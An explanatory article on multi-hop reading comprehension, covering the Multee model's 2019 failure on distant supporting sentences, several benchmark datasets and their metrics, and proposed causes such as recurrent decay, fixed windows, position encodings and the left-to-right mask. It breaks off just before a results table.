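# Why reading-comprehension models miss supporting sentences that lie far apart

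## What does it take to answer a question from several sentences?

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from an accompanying text. Often one sentence holds the whole answer, but sometimes the answer depends on two or more sentences, which may be far apart. In 2019 the developers of one question-answering model reported a failure in which the model focused its attention on the most relevant sentence, ignored the others and got the answer wrong.

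1. Edda Voss cast the bell that hangs in the church tower at Tarn.
2. The tower is older than the bell and leans a little to the west.
3. Visitors can climb it on Saturdays.
4. Jonas Reck, who painted the ceiling of the choir, grew up in Lund.
5. A storm in 1911 broke two of the windows.
6. Edda Voss grew up in Bergen.

*Question: In which town did the person who cast the bell at Tarn grow up?*

The answer is Bergen, and a reader needs sentences 1 and 6 to find it. These are the *supporting sentences*. Sentences 2 to 5 are *distractors*, which are in the input but do not help. Some distractors are more misleading than others. A reader would not mistake the storm for an answer, but sentence 4 also describes a person growing up in a town, so a reader who had forgotten sentence 1 could only guess between Lund and Bergen.

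Each step of the chain is a *hop*. The first hop goes from the question to Edda Voss, using sentence 1, and the second goes from Edda Voss to Bergen, using sentence 6. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) instead counts hops by the number of separate pieces of text a question needs, not the number of inferences. Both counts are two in this example, but they can differ when one sentence supports two inferences.

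Edda Voss is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that links one supporting sentence to the next. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, explain the term with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge is Thom Yorke. Voss's name does not appear in the question about the bell, which makes the second supporting sentence, sentence 6, harder to find than sentence 1. Sentence 1 shares "cast", "bell" and "Tarn" with the question, while sentence 6 shares only the reference to growing up, as does sentence 4.

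Some questions need no bridge. Answering "Did Edda Voss and Jonas Reck grow up in the same town?" takes sentences 4 and 6, but both names are in the question, so a reader can find either sentence without having read the other.

### How a network reads the passage

A neural network works on numbers, so it first turns each word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Older methods gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. This is a problem for a word like "choir", which means part of a building in sentence 4 and a group of singers elsewhere. A *contextualised encoder* gives each word, or each sentence, a vector that depends on the text around it.

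Peters, Neumann and colleagues built an influential early example, ELMo, from recurrent networks (*Deep contextualized word representations*, 2018). A recurrent network processes text one word at a time, and at each word it computes a new fixed-size summary from the previous summary and the current word. ELMo runs one such network from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their summaries at each word, so the vector for "choir" can draw on words on both sides of it. But the bell in sentence 1 can influence the vector for "Bergen" only if some trace of it survives in the summary at every word in between, which takes 56 steps even in this short passage.

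A recurrent network passes information through a text one position at a time, so the path between two positions grows with the distance between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *transformer*, which uses a mechanism called attention to let each position draw directly on every other. Within one layer, the path between two positions is the same length whether they are neighbours or a thousand words apart.

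Attention works as follows. From its current vector, each position computes a *query* (roughly, what it is looking for), a *key* (what it offers to a search) and a *value* (what it passes on). To update one position, the network compares that position's query *q* with the keys *k*₁ to *k*ₙ of all *n* positions and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i$$

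The dot product *q · k*ᵢ is large when the query and key match. Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with *d*. The fraction on the left is the *softmax* function, which makes every αᵢ positive and makes them add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values *v*ᵢ, and each αᵢ is an *attention weight*, the share that position *i* gets in that average.

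Softmax divides weight quite unevenly because it exponentiates the scores. Suppose a model has one vector per sentence and, after scaling, sentence 1 of the passage scores 4, sentence 6 scores 2 and the other four score 0. Sentence 1 then gets a weight of 0.83, sentence 6 gets 0.11, and the remaining sentences get about 0.015 each. Sentence 6 scores half as high as sentence 1 but gets less than a seventh of its weight. Since the weights must sum to 1, sentence 6 can gain weight only if the weight of at least one other sentence falls.

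A single weighted average also blurs the information it combines, as Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge. To counter this, they run several attention computations, or *heads*, side by side (eight in their base model), each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and stack the result in six layers. One head can favour sentence 1 while another favours sentence 6, so the network may still have access to a sentence that one head gives little weight.

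The two main transformer designs differ in which positions in the text each position can draw on. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name in which every word can draw on the words before and after it. The model trains largely by predicting hidden words from their surroundings, with 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen for prediction. The GPT models are *decoder-only*, which means they learn to predict the next token and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without this limit, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model learning to continue "The boy ate the" could take the answer, "apple", directly from the input. The network enforces the limit by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

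Sentence order therefore matters for multi-sentence questions in a decoder-only model. In the passage as it stands, the vectors for sentence 6 can incorporate the fact that Voss cast the bell. If sentence 6 came first, they could not, because that fact would come later. Some position after both sentences would have to combine them, such as a position in the question if the question follows the passage. Devlin and colleagues thought in 2018 that the left-to-right restriction could be very harmful for question answering.

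Decoder-only models are still the dominant design for large language models, mostly because they generate text so readily, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of decoders and two-way encoders in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained five pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data, varying only the direction of attention and the training objective within each pair. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion. So at equal size, restricting attention to one direction does seem to hurt performance on tasks that are purely about understanding a given text, though the largest of these models is far smaller than current commercial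 ones.

### The datasets and their scores

An early sign that multi-sentence questions are harder came from MCTest, a set of children's stories with multiple-choice questions. Narasimhan and Barzilay (2015), in *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations*, tested a model that picked one sentence per question and answered from it. On the smaller of two test sets, with 240 questions, it got about 83% of the single-sentence questions right and 60% of the multi-sentence ones. The gap was narrower on the larger set, 71% against 58%. The model is dated and relied on hand-designed features such as word matches, and some gap was to be expected because it could use only one sentence. Their best model on the small set could combine two sentences and got 65% of the multi-sentence questions right, but it considered only pairs at most four sentences apart.

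Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, cite the 83% and 60% as a reason for building **MultiRC**, a dataset in which every question is meant to need several sentences. It has 871 paragraphs, averaging 14 sentences each, from seven kinds of source including news, fiction and school science books. Crowd workers wrote the questions and marked the sentences that each one requires. Other workers then saw a question with just one of its marked sentences, and the question failed if most of them judged any one sentence enough to answer it. Of the 9,872 questions, 5,825 passed. On the dataset's web page, CogComp's *MultiRC*, the sample paragraph is about young animals at play, and the answer to "What do human children learn by playing games and sports?" (to follow rules, and to work together) draws on sentences 12 and 13. The required sentences for a question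 are on average only 2.4 sentences apart, so MultiRC mostly tests whether models can combine sentences that are close together.

A MultiRC question has about five answer options, and a model must judge each one because any number may be correct. Scoring uses *precision*, the share of the chosen options that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct options that the model chose. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. MultiRC uses two versions of F1. **F1m** averages precision and recall separately over all questions, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. **F1a** pools the options of all questions and computes precision and recall once. Suppose a model chooses only one option on a first question, which is one of two correct options. On a second question with four correct options, it chooses four options, two of them correct. F1m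 is 0.60 and F1a is 0.55, because the second question has more chosen and correct options and so counts for more in the pool.

Khashabi and colleagues report a human F1 of 88.1% in the abstract in the conference's online archive. The paper's results table has lower human scores on a subset of the data, with an F1m of 86.4% on development questions and 84.3% on test questions. The archived abstract also lists more questions and paragraphs than the paper does, so it may describe another version of the dataset. On the test questions, tossing a coin for each option yields an F1m of about 47%, and a simple word-overlap model gets 67%.

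The other three datasets ask for a short answer, usually a name, a date or "yes" or "no". **Exact match** gives one point if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and zero otherwise. **Answer F1** gives partial credit for shared words. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Barack Obama" and "President Barack Obama", which score 0.8 against each other because two of the three words in the longer name match both words in the shorter one. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so "Bergen in Norway" would be a correct answer to the question about the bell but get an F1 of only 0.5.

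**HotpotQA** has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard setting, a model gets ten paragraphs: the two needed to answer the question (the *gold* paragraphs) and eight distractors that a search engine returned for the question. Yang and colleagues shuffled the ten, so the distance between the gold paragraphs is random. The workers also marked the supporting sentences, called "supporting facts", and a model can be scored separately on finding them. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that about 80% of the questions involve a bridge and 20% are comparisons. Human F1 on the answers is 91.4%. The 2018 baseline model reached 58%, and only 67% when given just the supporting sentences, so the distractors were only part of the difficulty.

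**2WikiMultiHopQA** is larger, with 192,606 questions. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated them from templates, using Wikipedia articles and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (person, father, person). Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two or four of them gold, and is annotated with the supporting sentences and the triples that lead to the answer. Some questions are comparisons, some are ordinary bridge questions, and some combine the two, such as which of two films has the older director. In a fourth type, the bridge is especially hard to spot. Answering "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" requires finding his father first, but as *ConRAG* (2026) points out, nothing in the wording of such a question hints at the intermediate person.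 Automatic generation also introduced errors. Ho and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not match the database fact.

**MuSiQue** has 24,814 questions of two, three or four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues built them from existing single-hop questions. Answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", for example, requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Because earlier datasets can often be solved without combining sentences, they deleted the first answer from the second question and kept the pair only if a trained model then failed to answer. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The annotation gives the sub-questions, their answers and the supporting paragraphs but doesn't label single sentences, so distances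 in MuSiQue can only be measured between paragraphs. When the same crowd workers answered samples from three datasets, they found MuSiQue the hardest, with an F1 of 78.0%, compared with 84.5% on HotpotQA and 83.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on all 2,417 of MuSiQue's development questions, by exact match against a list of accepted aliases for each answer.

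## Where was the failure observed, and in what kind of model?

The model was Multee, a question-answering network from the last months before transformers took over the field. Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, built it to answer multi-sentence questions with a network designed for a different task, textual entailment, and described the failure in a short passage near the end of the paper. (Trivedi later led the work on MuSiQue too.)

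### Question answering as entailment

One text, the *premise*, entails another, the *hypothesis*, if a person who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. For example, "Visitors can climb the tower on Saturdays" entails "The tower is sometimes open to visitors". By 2019 researchers had two large collections of labelled sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, and networks trained on them had become accurate at judging whether one sentence entails another.

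A multiple-choice question becomes an entailment problem when someone rewrites the question and a candidate answer as a statement, called a hypothesis. One hypothesis is "The person who cast the bell at Tarn grew up in Bergen", and another is the same sentence with "Lund" in place of "Bergen". The network then estimates the probability that the passage entails each hypothesis.

The difficulty is that these networks learned to compare one sentence with one other sentence, whereas a passage has many. There are two easy ways around this, and Trivedi and colleagues used both as baselines. If *f* is the entailment network, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sentences of the passage and *H* is the hypothesis, then

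$$\text{Max} = \max_i f(P_i, H), \qquad \text{Concat} = f(P_1 P_2 \dots P_n, H)$$

*Max* judges each sentence alone and keeps the highest score. *Concat* joins the sentences into one long premise and judges that once.

The paper gives the example of a question about where Facebook was launched. The correct answer is Cambridge, but establishing it requires combining the first and third of four sentences. Max cannot combine sentences, so it selects Silicon Valley because the second sentence alone comes close to "Facebook was launched in Silicon Valley". Concat has the first and third sentences in its premise, but the second and fourth are also there and lower its confidence in Cambridge. A survey, *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), attributes this weakness to entailment models' usual lack of training in filtering out irrelevant information.

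Max does no better on the bell. It evaluates each sentence separately, so it can't combine sentence 1 with the others and has no basis for choosing between Lund and Bergen.

### How Multee works

Multee weights each sentence by its relevance to the hypothesis, then uses the weights to combine what the entailment network computed for each sentence. The entailment network is ESIM, a recurrent design from 2017. It encodes the premise and the hypothesis, compares their words through *cross-attention* (attention from the words of one text to those of the other), processes the result further and outputs a classification.

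The relevance weights come from three steps:

1. ESIM compares each sentence *P*ᵢ with the hypothesis. Multee takes the vector just before the final classification, *x*ᵢ, which represents whatever in that sentence bears on the hypothesis.
2. A *BiLSTM* runs over the vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its running summary keeps, and a BiLSTM is a pair of them, one for each direction. Its output for sentence *i* is a new vector *c*ᵢ that can reflect the sentences around it.
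3. A linear layer turns each *c*ᵢ into a score, and a softmax over all the sentences turns the scores into *sentence relevance weights*, αᵢ = softmax(*Wᵀc*ᵢ + *b*).

The distance between sentences matters in the second step. For *c*₆ to represent sentence 6 of the bell passage as more than a sentence about somebody's childhood, information from sentence 1 has to reach it, and the BiLSTM can carry that information only through sentences 2 to 5.

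This BiLSTM also gets no benefit from the entailment data, because SNLI and MultiNLI contain only sentence pairs. It trains only on the question-answering data, which for MultiRC is 5,131 questions on 456 paragraphs (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*). The marked sentences in MultiRC help somewhat, because Multee's training penalizes relevance weights that disagree with the marks.

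Multee then combines the sentences at two depths of the entailment network. At the final layer, each sentence has one vector *h*ᵢ, and the passage vector is the weighted sum Σαᵢ*h*ᵢ. In the softmax example from the previous section, sentence 1 would have a weight of 0.83 in this sum, and sentence 6, which contains "Bergen", would have a weight of 0.11.

The other depth is the cross-attention layer, where ESIM has a table for each sentence, with a row for every hypothesis word and a column for every word of the sentence. Multee multiplies each table by its sentence's relevance weight, αᵢ, joins the tables side by side and rescales every row to sum to 1. The layers above then process the passage as a single premise in which less relevant sentences count for less. If the rows within each sentence already summed to 1, a sentence with a weight of 0.05 gets 5% of each hypothesis word's attention,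 however well its words match. Multee concatenates the passage vectors from the two depths, and a small final network turns them into a probability.

The two baselines are limiting cases of the same scheme. The scheme becomes Max if the combining happens at the very top of the network, by taking the largest entailment score, with all weights equal to 1. It becomes Concat if the combining happens at the very bottom, where the network has only word vectors, provided those vectors don't depend on context.

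Trivedi and colleagues tried both ELMo's context-dependent word vectors and the fixed ones of an older method, GloVe. Before training on MultiRC, they also used a separate program to find what each pronoun referred to, and replaced the pronoun with the full phrase if that phrase was in another sentence. They did this because they thought the datasets were too small for the model to learn to resolve pronouns by itself.

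### How well it did

The second test dataset, OpenBookQA, has science questions with four options, one of them correct, and no passage. A search program has to supply the sentences, as a list of separate facts. Multee skips the BiLSTM over sentence vectors in this case, because neighbouring sentences in the list have no particular connection.

These are the test scores, in percent. Exact match on MultiRC requires a model to judge every option of a question correctly.

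| Model | OpenBookQA accuracy | MultiRC F1a | MultiRC F1m | MultiRC exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multee, ELMo | 54.8 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 24.5 |
| Concat, ELMo | 47.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 18.0 |
| Max, ELMo | 45.2 | 66.7 | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Multee, GloVe | 55.8 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 19.0 |
| Concat, GloVe | 42.6 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 16.3 |
| Max, GloVe | 47.6 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 18.2 |

On OpenBookQA, Multee beats the better baseline by 7 or 8 points, well beyond the paper's 95% confidence interval of 4.3 points for baseline accuracy. On MultiRC, it leads Concat by only 1.2 or 1.3 points of F1m, where the interval is 1.3 points. The gain in exact match is clearer with ELMo, at about 5 points over Max.

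Multee was a strong model for its time. OpenAI's first GPT, a transformer, reached only 52.8% on OpenBookQA, even with several copies voting as an ensemble. On MultiRC's development questions, the GPT ensemble got an F1m of 70.3%, against 73.0% for Multee with ELMo. A version of GPT with extra training on a large set of school reading exams roughly matched Multee. The failure was therefore not due to Multee being a weak model, although the comparison leaves out BERT.

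Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller on MultiRC because distraction matters less there. The other sentences in a MultiRC paragraph are often irrelevant but seldom point to a wrong answer, whereas the OpenBookQA search is designed to retrieve as many sentences for each wrong option as for the right one. That may well explain the difference, but irrelevant sentences also did considerable harm on MultiRC, at least to another model. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT on the development questions, its F1m rose from 68.7% with the full paragraphs to 78.1% with only the sentences that annotators had marked. Selecting the right sentences could therefore improve results considerably, and Multee's relevance weights seem to have captured only a small part of that improvement.

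The paper's *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time, point the same way. They use the GloVe version, to judge by the scores. Setting all relevance weights to 1 lowers OpenBookQA accuracy from 55.8% to 50.6%. On MultiRC's development questions the effects are much smaller:

| Relevance weights | F1a | F1m |
|---|---|---|
| All set to 1 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Learned from the answers alone | 67.4 | 71.0 |
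| Learned with the marked sentences as well | 68.3 | 71.7 |

Learning the weights without the marks barely improves F1a, and adding the marks raises it by about a point. Combining at both depths also helps mainly on OpenBookQA, where using only the final layer gives 51.0% and using only cross-attention gives 45.8%. On MultiRC, using only the final layer matches the combination on F1a and scores 0.2 points lower on F1m.

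Pre-training on entailment follows the same pattern. Without it, Multee falls to 42.2% on OpenBookQA but loses only a point of F1m on the MultiRC test questions. The baselines depend on it far more, since training from scratch lowers F1m on the development questions from 70.3% to 44.0% for Max and from 70.7% to 50.4% for Concat.

### The failure

Multee gives every sentence an explicit weight, so its developers could compare the weights with the sentences that the annotators had marked. With the training penalty they adopted, the model tended to spread weight over several sentences, especially ones close to the marked sentences, whereas another penalty they tried concentrated the weight on one or two. To explain the spread, they guessed that the model had learned to use the BiLSTM to bring in information from neighbouring sentences. That would help on MultiRC, where more than 60% of the development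 questions have at least one pair of required sentences that are adjacent.

Trivedi and colleagues write that when the relevant sentences are far apart, the model has difficulty representing the dependency between them. It focuses its attention on the most relevant sentence and misses the others, and "when these unattended but relevant sentences contain the answer, the model fails."

One success and one failure from MultiRC illustrate this. In the success, the hypothesis is that the tree a girl called Mandy drew for her teacher had red and yellow leaves and apples. Three consecutive sentences establish it: Mandy painted a tree for her teacher, the picture had red and yellow leaves, and it had apples. The surrounding sentences are about Mandy's talent and another child's snack.

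In the failed example, the automatically rewritten hypothesis is "your legos needs sorted by size and shape". The passage begins with a younger sister who has mixed up all of your LEGO parts, which you now have to put back into their original categories. The fourth sentence gives the method, "You sort them by size and shape". It matches most of the hypothesis but calls the parts only "them". The answer, "LEGO", is in the first sentence. A model that gave most weight to the fourth sentence and little to the first would have evidence that something needs sorting, but not of what that thing is.

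"Far apart" here means only a modest distance. Two sentences, totaling 17 words, separate the first sentence from the fourth. By that standard, the six-sentence passage about the bell counts as a long-range problem.

The two examples differ in whether the pronouns were resolved, as well as in distance. In the Mandy passage, the pronoun program inserted the full phrase "a picture of a tree for her teacher" into both the sentence about the leaves and the one about the apples, so each sentence is explicitly connected to Mandy's tree. In the LEGO passage, the program left "them" unchanged. Had it substituted "your LEGO parts", the fourth sentence would have been enough on its own. The failure could therefore come from the unresolved pronoun as much as from the distance to the first sentence, although that distance may be why the program didn't resolve the pronoun.

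A single example can't show which of these readings is right, and the paper has no figures that could. It doesn't break accuracy down by the distance between required sentences or count how many of Multee's errors follow the pattern. Trivedi and colleagues also didn't move the required sentences of a failed question closer together to see whether the answer changed. The 60% figure can't replace these tests, because a question with three required sentences can have two side by side and the third at the other end of the paragraph. The paper reports an observation by people who had examined their model's weights, and a plausible explanation that they did not test.

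The training data could also explain the failure. If the supporting sentences for most training questions are next to each other, a model can do well by favouring the neighbours of the best match, and it gets little training in finding sentences further away. Other systems of the time had the same expectation built in by hand. Wang and colleagues trained a program to pick out supporting sentences and gave it rules that adjacent sentences tend to be alike in relevance and that the supporting sentences for a question lie within a window of eight. On this view, the BiLSTM might have been able to connect distant sentences if more of the training questions had required it.

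It is also uncertain how far the observation extends beyond Multee, because transformers are built differently. Multee's encoder was recurrent at every level, from the word vectors (where it used ELMo) to the BiLSTM over the sentence vectors. Multee also had a single set of relevance weights for each hypothesis, which scaled down a low-weight sentence at both of the depths where the model combined information. A transformer has neither feature, because it links positions directly and has several attention heads. It might still miss distant sentences, but establishing that would take separate experiments.

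## Why does information from a distant sentence get lost?

Multee can identify sentence 6 of the bell passage as relevant only if information from sentence 1 reaches the vector for sentence 6. Researchers have proposed several ways this transfer can fail. Each applies to only some kinds of network, and some have stronger evidence than others.

### Decay in recurrent networks

Because a recurrent network's summary has a fixed size, taking in new text means giving up some of the old. An LSTM controls the exchange with gates:

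$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t$$

The new summary *c*ₜ mixes the old summary with new content *g*ₜ. The *forget gate* *f*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary is kept, and the input gate *i*ₜ sets how much of the new content is added. Each entry of the summary has its own gates, and the network recomputes them at every step.

Suppose the forget gate stays at 0.7 for every sentence. Then 70% of a signal remains after one sentence, 49% after two and about 6% after eight. A gate of 0.95 would keep 66% over the same eight sentences. But a network that reads word by word takes many more steps, so even at 0.95 per word, only about 6% of the signal from "bell" remains 56 words later.

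An LSTM can learn to keep a gate close to 1 for information it will need later, so decay isn't inevitable. Decay alone also may not explain the LEGO example, because the two sentences are three steps apart in Multee's sentence-level BiLSTM, and a gate of 0.7 at each step would still pass on about a third of the signal.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text LSTM language models used. They trained the models to predict the next word of news articles and Wikipedia text, then removed all but the most recent words at test time. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 1% when they cut the context to about 150 tokens of news or 250 of Wikipedia. Changing a model's size affected its overall error but not how much earlier text it used.

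The models also used distant words differently from near ones. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled all the words more than 50 tokens back, the error didn't change, but when they replaced those words with random text, it rose. So beyond 50 tokens the models kept a rough record of which words had appeared, but not of their order. That is enough to guess a text's topic, but the bell question depends on who did what. A network like this might still have a record of "Voss", "Reck", "bell" and "choir" when it reaches the last sentence, but not of the fact that Voss cast the bell.

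These networks were language models, though, and distant text seldom helps much in predicting the next word. A network trained on questions about distant sentences might retain more.

Recurrence has since returned in *state-space models* such as Mamba, which also update a running state at every token but with a simpler rule that suits modern hardware. At each step the model multiplies every entry of the old state by a number between 0 and 1. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved what follows for one layer. If *x*ₛ is the input at position *s*, *y*ₜ the output at a later position *t*, and *A*ₘₐₓ the largest of those multipliers, then

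$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\!\left(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\right), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\!\left(\log \frac{1}{A_{\max}}\right)$$

The derivative on the left measures how much a small change in the input affects the output, and it falls exponentially with distance. With a largest multiplier of 0.99, less than 1% of the effect remains after 500 tokens, compared with about 60% at 0.999. The theorem therefore allows a long memory if the multipliers are close enough to 1.

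In practice, a token's measured influence in Mamba fell exponentially with distance, both before training and throughout it. Wang, Cai and colleagues also hid a false statement in long documents and asked two 7-billion-parameter models to retrieve it. The transformer, Mistral, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba did worse when it was near the beginning. Fixing one multiplier at 1 and another at 0 improved recall of distant tokens, which is good evidence that the multipliers were part of the cause.

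Sun and Hsieh's broader comparison, *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024), supports this. They trained six models of about half a billion parameters on the same text, shuffled the earlier part of long inputs and measured how much the vectors of later tokens changed. The two fully recurrent models responded mainly to nearby changes. Models that mixed recurrence with attention reflected the whole input better. Developers now often build such hybrids to make up for state-space models' weaker verbatim recall, according to *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025).

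### Fixed windows

BERT loses distant information because it accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, not because a running summary fades. A longer text has to be split into windows, and attention doesn't cross from one window to another, so two supporting sentences in different windows can't affect each other's vectors. A text of 2,000 tokens fills four windows, and two supporting sentences placed in it at random land in different windows about three times out of four. A later component can still compare the windows, but only through vectors that the encoder computed separately. Overlapping the windows helps only when both sentences fit inside one of them.

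This follows from the design and needs no experiment. Tests of how well BERT used distant text inside a window show fairly good results.

Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, tested grammatical agreement, as in "The keys to the door are on the table", where the plural "are" depends on "keys" and not on the nearer noun "door". They hid the noun in almost a million such examples from 26 languages. BERT passed if it gave nouns with the right grammatical features a higher average probability than nouns with the wrong ones. It passed 94.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell slightly but steadily as the two agreeing words moved further apart, and more steeply as the number of misleading nouns, such as "door", grew. Some examples were easier because other words revealed the answer, as when a French article shows whether its noun is plural.

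He and Choi (2019), in *Establishing Strong Baselines for the New Decade*, found something similar in semantic parsing, the task of labelling how the words of a sentence relate in meaning. They compared a parser that used BERT's vectors with one that used older, fixed word vectors. As sentences got longer, the scores of the parser with fixed vectors dropped faster on two of three annotation schemes and at a similar rate on the third. In "Share earnings are reported on a fully diluted basis, by company tradition", the parser with BERT correctly labelled "tradition" as the criterion for the reporting, while the other labelled it as the party doing the reporting.

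Both tests stay within single sentences, so they don't show that BERT could link facts from different ones. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced how much each input word contributed to BERT's vectors, using texts that averaged 58 tokens. They found that some distant words had a visible effect, but most of the context in a vector came from nearby words. Because BERT's attention can reach any position equally easily, they concluded that the model had learned this preference from its training text. Such a preference would make BERT less likely to connect distant sentences, though still able to.

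Later encoders can take in more text. In Longformer, from 2020, most tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, within a *sliding window* that moves along with each token. Sentences further apart than one window can still influence each other, because information can move one window further in every layer. If a token can attend to itself and the 256 tokens before it, information needs four layers to cross 1,000 tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed the left-to-right version of this scheme and proved that, given enough layers, information from the first token reaches every later one. Large language models mostly no longer have this problem with texts of ordinary length. The Llama 3.1 models that Sun and Hsieh tested have context windows of 128,000 tokens, so window size does not explain why such a model would miss a sentence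 in a few pages of text.

### Position encodings

Without extra information, two-way attention ignores word order, so each word would get the same vector in "Voss taught Reck" as in "Reck taught Voss". A *position encoding* supplies the order, and some encodings also bias attention toward nearby tokens.

The clearest case is ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a penalty of 0.01 per token multiplies the weight of a token 500 positions back by *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. This decay is deliberate. As expected, the transformer with ALiBi in Sun and Hsieh's comparison relied on local context much as the recurrent models did.

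*Rotary position encoding*, or RoPE, is far more common in current models, and researchers disagree about its effect. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. If the query's arrow and the matching key's arrow point the same way before rotation, and each turns by θ radians per token, their contribution to the dot product is proportional to cos(*m*θ) when the tokens are *m* positions apart.

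The pairs turn at different speeds. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token, so its contribution drops from 1 to −0.99 after three tokens and is back at 0.96 after six. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and its contribution is still 0.995 after 1,000 tokens. For a query and key that match perfectly, the sum over all pairs tends to shrink with distance as more pairs rotate out of alignment. RoPE's developers presented this decay as one of its advantages, and it became a standard explanation for why language models neglect distant text.

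Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, argue that this explanation depends on the query and key matching perfectly. If their arrows start out misaligned, they can come into line as the distance grows, which raises their score. They proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention at that distance. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. They found that Gemma 7B, a trained language model, relied mostly on the slow pairs, which hardly change over a few thousand tokens. A few attention heads used the fast pairs to pick out a particular position, such as the previous token.

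Wu, Wang and colleagues derived a decay for RoPE, but only for a single slowly rotating pair of dimensions in which the query and key are nearly aligned. This decay is much weaker than ALiBi's, so the two results are compatible.

More recently, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes the problem as instability and defines two failures. In *semantic reversal*, a change of distance alone flips which of two keys scores higher. For the query "country", for example, "France" might score higher than "chair" at one distance and lower at another. In *positional insensitivity*, moving a token by one place changes its score too little for the model to tell neighbouring positions apart. RoPE's fast-rotating pairs of dimensions cause reversals, and its slow-rotating pairs cause insensitivity. Under the conditions of the paper's theorem, a given comparison of two keys must suffer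 at least one of these failures beyond a certain length.

Across 49 long-text test settings, reversal was the main problem in reasoning tasks and insensitivity was the main problem in retrieval tasks. Rescaling the fast pairs without further training raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the largest gains, not averages, but they show that the encoding itself can cause errors on long inputs. For a multi-sentence question, reversal would mean that a distractor outscores a supporting sentence at some distances but not others, which differs from a steady loss.

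Researchers have not settled whether attention should decay with distance, and two proposed replacements for RoPE, both named HoPE, take opposite approaches. *HoPE* (2024) removes long-term decay on the grounds that models now have to retrieve information from anywhere in a text. *HoPE* (2025) makes attention fall steadily with distance, because RoPE's ups and downs prevent stable long-range links. Both report better results than existing encodings. If removing decay and enforcing it can both help, decay is probably not what matters most about RoPE.

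### The left-to-right mask

Because of the left-to-right mask, a decoder-only model has to encode an early document without the information in later ones.

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects answers. They arranged the gold documents for MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions in three orders: the order of the reasoning steps (*forward*), the reverse (*backward*), and the order in the original dataset. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion.

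Before any extra training, the order of the documents barely mattered. Qwen2.5 7B answered 28.6% of the questions correctly with the original order, 29.3% with the forward order and 26.8% with the backward order. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the backward order than with the forward one. If the mask were a major obstacle for these models, a clearer pattern should have appeared. The models may have combined the documents only at the end of the prompt, where every document is visible, or barely combined them.

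Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on MuSiQue's training questions, once with the ordinary mask and once with a two-way mask that let every position in the input draw on every other. This table shows the accuracy with the original order, in percent, and how many points higher accuracy was with the forward order than with the backward order.

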